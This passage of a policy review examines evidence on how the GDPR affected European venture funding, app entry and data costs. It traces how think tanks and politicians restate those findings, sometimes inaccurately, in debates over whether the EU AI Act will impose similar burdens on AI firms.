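However, the number of successful new apps fell by 40 percent, when it should have held steady if Google had mostly been blocking junk. This is the strongest evidence that useful apps were lost too. It is not decisive, because some junk is popular. Kollnig and Binns describe clones that copy the code of a paid app and add advertising trackers. In the survey, 8.6 percent of developers said they had prepared an app but not launched it because of the GDPR. This supports the claim that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps, but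 it does not suggest a reduction as large as half.

Other evidence on new products points to smaller effects. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes research on German firms that found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. The firms' sales shifted slightly from products new to the market towards products new only to the firm. The review concludes that the GDPR has harmed innovation overall, but also that the Oxford reply casts "serious doubt" on the app study. It does not discuss the fall in entry on Apple's store.

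Kesler, a co-author, still listed the study on his website as a working paper, dated 2023, in January 2026. The closest the economists have come to answering is a June 2022 interview in which Waldfogel accepted that Google had done some cleaning up of its own and called the Apple data "fragmentary". Kollnig and Binns asked for app stores to publish statistics on how they police apps. A quarterly count of the submissions Google rejected would show how much of the fall in entry came from its reviewers and how much from developers who never submitted an app.

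## How the findings are used and contested in the AI Act debate

Politicians, business groups and think tanks use the studies of venture deals, websites and apps to support two claims. The first is that the GDPR itself slows AI in Europe, because AI systems need data. The second is that the AI Act will do to AI companies what the GDPR did to startups. Economists can test the first claim with data from after 2018, but the second is a forecast about duties that mostly have not taken effect. Many contributors to the debate do not distinguish between the two claims.

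### The case that the AI Act repeats the GDPR

In his 2024 report, *The future of European competitiveness*, Draghi treated EU data and AI rules as parts of one burden. He counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that limits on storing and processing data raise compliance costs and make it harder to assemble large data sets for training AI. The AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models trained with computing power above a set threshold. National authorities often go beyond what EU law requires, a practice known as gold-plating. Draghi concluded that only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that some young technology companies may stay out of the EU altogether.

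Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, made a similar argument in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. He cited the economists' findings of a 26.1 percent fall in venture deals, a halving of new apps and a gain in Google's market share, and attributed these changes largely to fixed costs. He also blamed uneven national rules, since the GDPR lets member states set their own rules in 15 areas.

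Garicano told of a small Spanish company whose database of business contacts shrank from 300,000 firms to 15,000 on the day the GDPR began to apply, because it needed explicit consent. Consent is only one of the law's six legal grounds for processing personal data, so the company may have deleted more than it had to. The GDPR would still have caused that loss, because a small firm that cannot afford a legal opinion has to interpret the law cautiously.

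*Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, extends the argument to the AI Act and describes both laws as burdens that only large firms can afford. This is plausible, because Decarolis and Firullo found in *Exploring the economic impact of GDPR* that much of the GDPR's cost comes from legal interpretation, documentation and monitoring, which firms pay for every year. A startup that sells software for sorting job applications will need all three under the AI Act, however few customers it has. Until the technical standards are ready, it will also have to guess how much documentation is enough, and authorities in different countries may give different answers.

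### How figures change in quotation

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, wrote in 2018 that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had fallen by more than 50 percent since the GDPR. It had combined the two estimates that Jia, Jin and Wagman published that year, of 18 percent fewer deals and 40 percent less money per deal. If 82 percent of the deals remain and the average deal is 60 percent as large, total investment is 49 percent of what it was.

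ITIF multiplied correctly but used the unconverted logarithmic coefficient. With the converted figure of 33 percent, total funding was about 45 percent below the expected level. The confidence interval for the number of deals puts the shortfall between about 37 and 52 percent, before accounting for uncertainty in deal size.

The words "has fallen" are a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because both estimates compare Europe with the level implied by the American trend. According to Wagman, the total amount invested in Europe stayed flat from 2017 to 2018. ITIF mentioned the American comparison in its commentary but left it out of the headline sentence, which is the part people repeat.

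In 2025 ITIF wrote that venture capital investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26 percent relative to the United States since the GDPR. The 2021 article had found 26.1 percent fewer deals, and the amount invested could have fallen by more or less, depending on the size of the missing deals. The article's data also end in April 2019, while ITIF's wording suggests a loss that lasted until 2025. ITIF then gave the cumulative gap in venture investment between 2015 and 2024 as $1.21 trillion, although more than three of those ten years came before the GDPR applied.

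ITIF's source was *The Constitution of Innovation*, a 2025 paper by Garicano and co-authors, not the study itself. Garicano had correctly referred to deals in his newsletter, so either the later paper introduced the error or ITIF misread the paper.

Draghi's count of regulators changed in a similar way. He wrote that more than 270 regulators were active in digital networks, but EPICENTER wrote that the EU had introduced more than 270 digital regulation bodies in the past decade.

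People who cite the findings also tend to leave out doubts about them. Garicano, for example, attributed the exit of a third of the apps on Google Play to the GDPR without mentioning the objection that Google had removed many of them itself.

### Other explanations for Europe's lag

Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the worldwide influence of EU rules, argues that digital regulation is not the main reason Europe trails the United States in technology. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she points to four other causes. Europe has no real single market for digital services, its capital markets are shallow and divided by country, its bankruptcy laws and business culture punish failure, and it attracts too few skilled people from abroad.

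Draghi's own report supports much of this. It says the EU accounts for 5 percent of venture capital funds raised worldwide, compared with 52 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. Of the 147 startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the United States. Most of that period came before the GDPR applied. Draghi thought Europe's divided market reduced demand for venture capital, because companies that cannot grow across borders need less of it.

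The causes Bradford cites are compatible with the studies' findings. Shallow capital markets can explain why Europe was already so far behind, but they cannot by themselves explain why it lost ground after May 2018, because difference-in-differences removes the effect of lasting differences between places. If the GDPR cut European funding by 26 percent, undoing that loss would raise Europe's share of the world total from 5 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. This rough calculation assumes that funding fell in proportion to the number of deals, but it suggests that the GDPR accounts for only a small part of the gap with the United States.

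In *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, criticizes the European Commission for cutting rules without rigorously analyzing the expected effects or being open about who would gain and who would lose. The venture and app studies have a similar gap, because they estimate costs to firms and users, but only the app study tries to put a value on privacy.

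People can doubt the analogy with the AI Act and still criticize the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein, who judged the GDPR harmful to innovation overall, favor reforming it.

Some of the uncertainty comes from laws other than the GDPR. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) describes a planned EU data space for agriculture that would give farmers the exclusive right to set the terms for sharing their data. The Data Act gives that right to the makers of farm machines. Loosening the GDPR would not settle whether farmers or manufacturers can license the data to an AI developer.

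### Does the GDPR slow AI?

In September 2025, a year after his report, Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, called for a "radical simplification" of the GDPR. He said legal uncertainty over the use of public web data to train AI was causing costly delays. He cited research showing that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20 percent compared with American ones.

Draghi did not name the research, but the figure matches one in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024). The average increase was 20 percent in the first version and 22 percent in a February 2026 revision. The study measures how much data ordinary companies stored with a large cloud provider between 2015 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It does not examine training AI on web data.

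The economists, one of whom works at Microsoft Research, compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms in the same industries that operated only in the United States. Limiting the American group in this way reduces the chance that it includes firms that also had to comply with the GDPR. Two years after the law began to apply, the European firms stored about 26 percent less data than the American ones and did about 15 percent less computing.

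Computing fell because firms use it together with data. A retailer that keeps fewer customer records needs fewer hours of processing to analyze them. Demirer and colleagues estimated that data and computing can only partly replace each other, then calculated how much more expensive data must have become to explain the change in what firms bought.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total variable production costs |
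|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Total costs rose far less than the cost of data because most firms spend little on data. A software company with €10 million a year in variable costs would pay about €62,000 more. Across all EU firms in these industries, the increase is €18.1 billion a year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews the same evidence for Indian policymakers, concludes that the measured costs are smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggests, but fall mainly on small firms.

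The effect on an AI company could be larger. The software figures imply that data make up roughly 2 percent of a software firm's variable costs. If data made up 20 percent of an AI developer's variable costs, the same rise in the price of data would increase those costs by nearly 6 percent. But Demirer and colleagues found smaller increases in the cost of data at firms that rely heavily on computing, as AI developers do. Their estimates also leave out multinationals, effects on innovation and the fixed costs of compliance. Draghi's 20 percent figure therefore provides little evidence for or against the fixed-cost argument, although the study found that larger firms faced smaller increases.

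ECIPE, a trade policy think tank, wrote in *Why GDPR reform isn't enough* that the GDPR had curtailed the "availability" of cloud services, apparently referring to the same study. The study measured how much firms bought of these services, which were still on sale.

A more direct test is whether AI models reach Europe later. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organization, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of these releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to the United States. GovAI attributed 56 of the 68 cases, which apparently count the EU and Britain separately, mainly to regulation. The rules involved were most often on data protection, especially training with personal data. Models that handle images,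 audio or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models.

Britain kept a data protection law very similar to the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the text of the law is unlikely to explain the difference between 11 and 7 percent. GovAI suggests that EU authorities enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models. If so, clearer guidance could remove some of the delay without any change to the GDPR.

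The delays were also uneven. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU. Europeans had to wait only once for the model that ranked highest at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The web version came 71 days late, but software developers got access on the same day as Americans. Delays became rarer over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model. GovAI thinks American national security rules may now be the greater barrier, since export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and Mythos.

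The causes are less certain than the dates, because the researchers inferred the causes from public sources and a company that is not ready to launch may prefer to blame a regulator. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that data protection rules were stalling AI adoption and had left 11 percent of releases delayed or blocked. But the study did not measure adoption, and the 11 percent includes delays with other causes, such as shortages of computing power.

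### Which costs the AI Act shares

Like the GDPR, the AI Act imposes fixed costs, but on fewer companies. Almost every business holds personal data, whereas the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses and the most capable models. If a tenth of startups built high-risk systems and the Act cut their venture deals by a quarter, the total number of deals would fall by 2.5 percent. The cut would be serious for those startups, but a study as imprecise as the one from 2018 could not detect such a small fall in the total.

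The AI Act's burden falls hardest on small companies with high-risk products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* praises India's data protection law for reserving the strictest duties for the largest users of data. The AI Act instead bases its duties mainly on how a system is used, so a five-person company that sells hiring software has most of the same duties as a multinational, though its paperwork is simpler and the limits on its fines are lower. The rules for the most capable models use a threshold of computing power. Draghi objected that some leading models already exceed it, but companies that can afford that much computing can usually afford the legal work as well.

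Legal uncertainty is a problem under both laws. The GDPR requires firms to take "appropriate" measures given the risk and cost, and firms must work out what that means. The AI Act is similarly vague in places, but it could be easier to follow than the GDPR was in 2018 once the missing standards are published. Without them, developers of high-risk systems are in much the same position as the Spanish company with the contact database.

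Enforcement is likely to be uneven for high-risk systems, which authorities in each member state will supervise. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, so their developers deal mainly with one regulator.

The AI Act does not include the GDPR's limits on personal data. The GDPR requires a firm to collect data for a stated purpose and to keep no more than it needs, and Garicano argued that both principles conflict with training AI on large data sets. The AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for errors and bias, and under strict conditions it lets them use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find bias. The findings that depend most directly on restricting data, such as the drop in cloud storage and the loss of advertising revenue, therefore have no clear counterpart under the AI Act. The app study's 47 percent fall in entry is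 also a poor guide to the Act's effects, because the developer of a typical phone app would have few or no duties under it.

The AI Act's effect on market concentration is harder to predict. Under the GDPR, websites dropped small vendors partly because they feared liability. A bank that buys credit-scoring software under the AI Act may likewise prefer a large supplier whose paperwork it trusts. But a small company that passes the Act's conformity check could use the result to reassure the bank.

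Many companies will have to comply with both laws for the same product. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Cave and Botterman, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, found the EU's digital laws well targeted individually but very complex in combination. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, complains of duplicated duties and inconsistent definitions in its position paper *From Patchwork to Blueprint* (2025). Bitkom has an interest in lighter rules, but the Parliament's study reached a similar conclusion. Firms that already keep GDPR records may be able to reuse some of them, which would make complying with the AI Act cheaper than if it were the only such law, but they will have to do the work twice where the definitions differ.

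Nobody has yet measured an effect of the AI Act like those economists attribute to the GDPR. A GovAI study comes closest, and it found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. Its data cover only the first ten months of the duties for general-purpose models and end before August 2026, when the Commission could begin to enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

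Draghi said in 2025 that the Act's first bans had taken effect without major complications, and that a code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had made responsibilities clearer. He called for a pause only on the high-risk duties, until their drawbacks were better understood.
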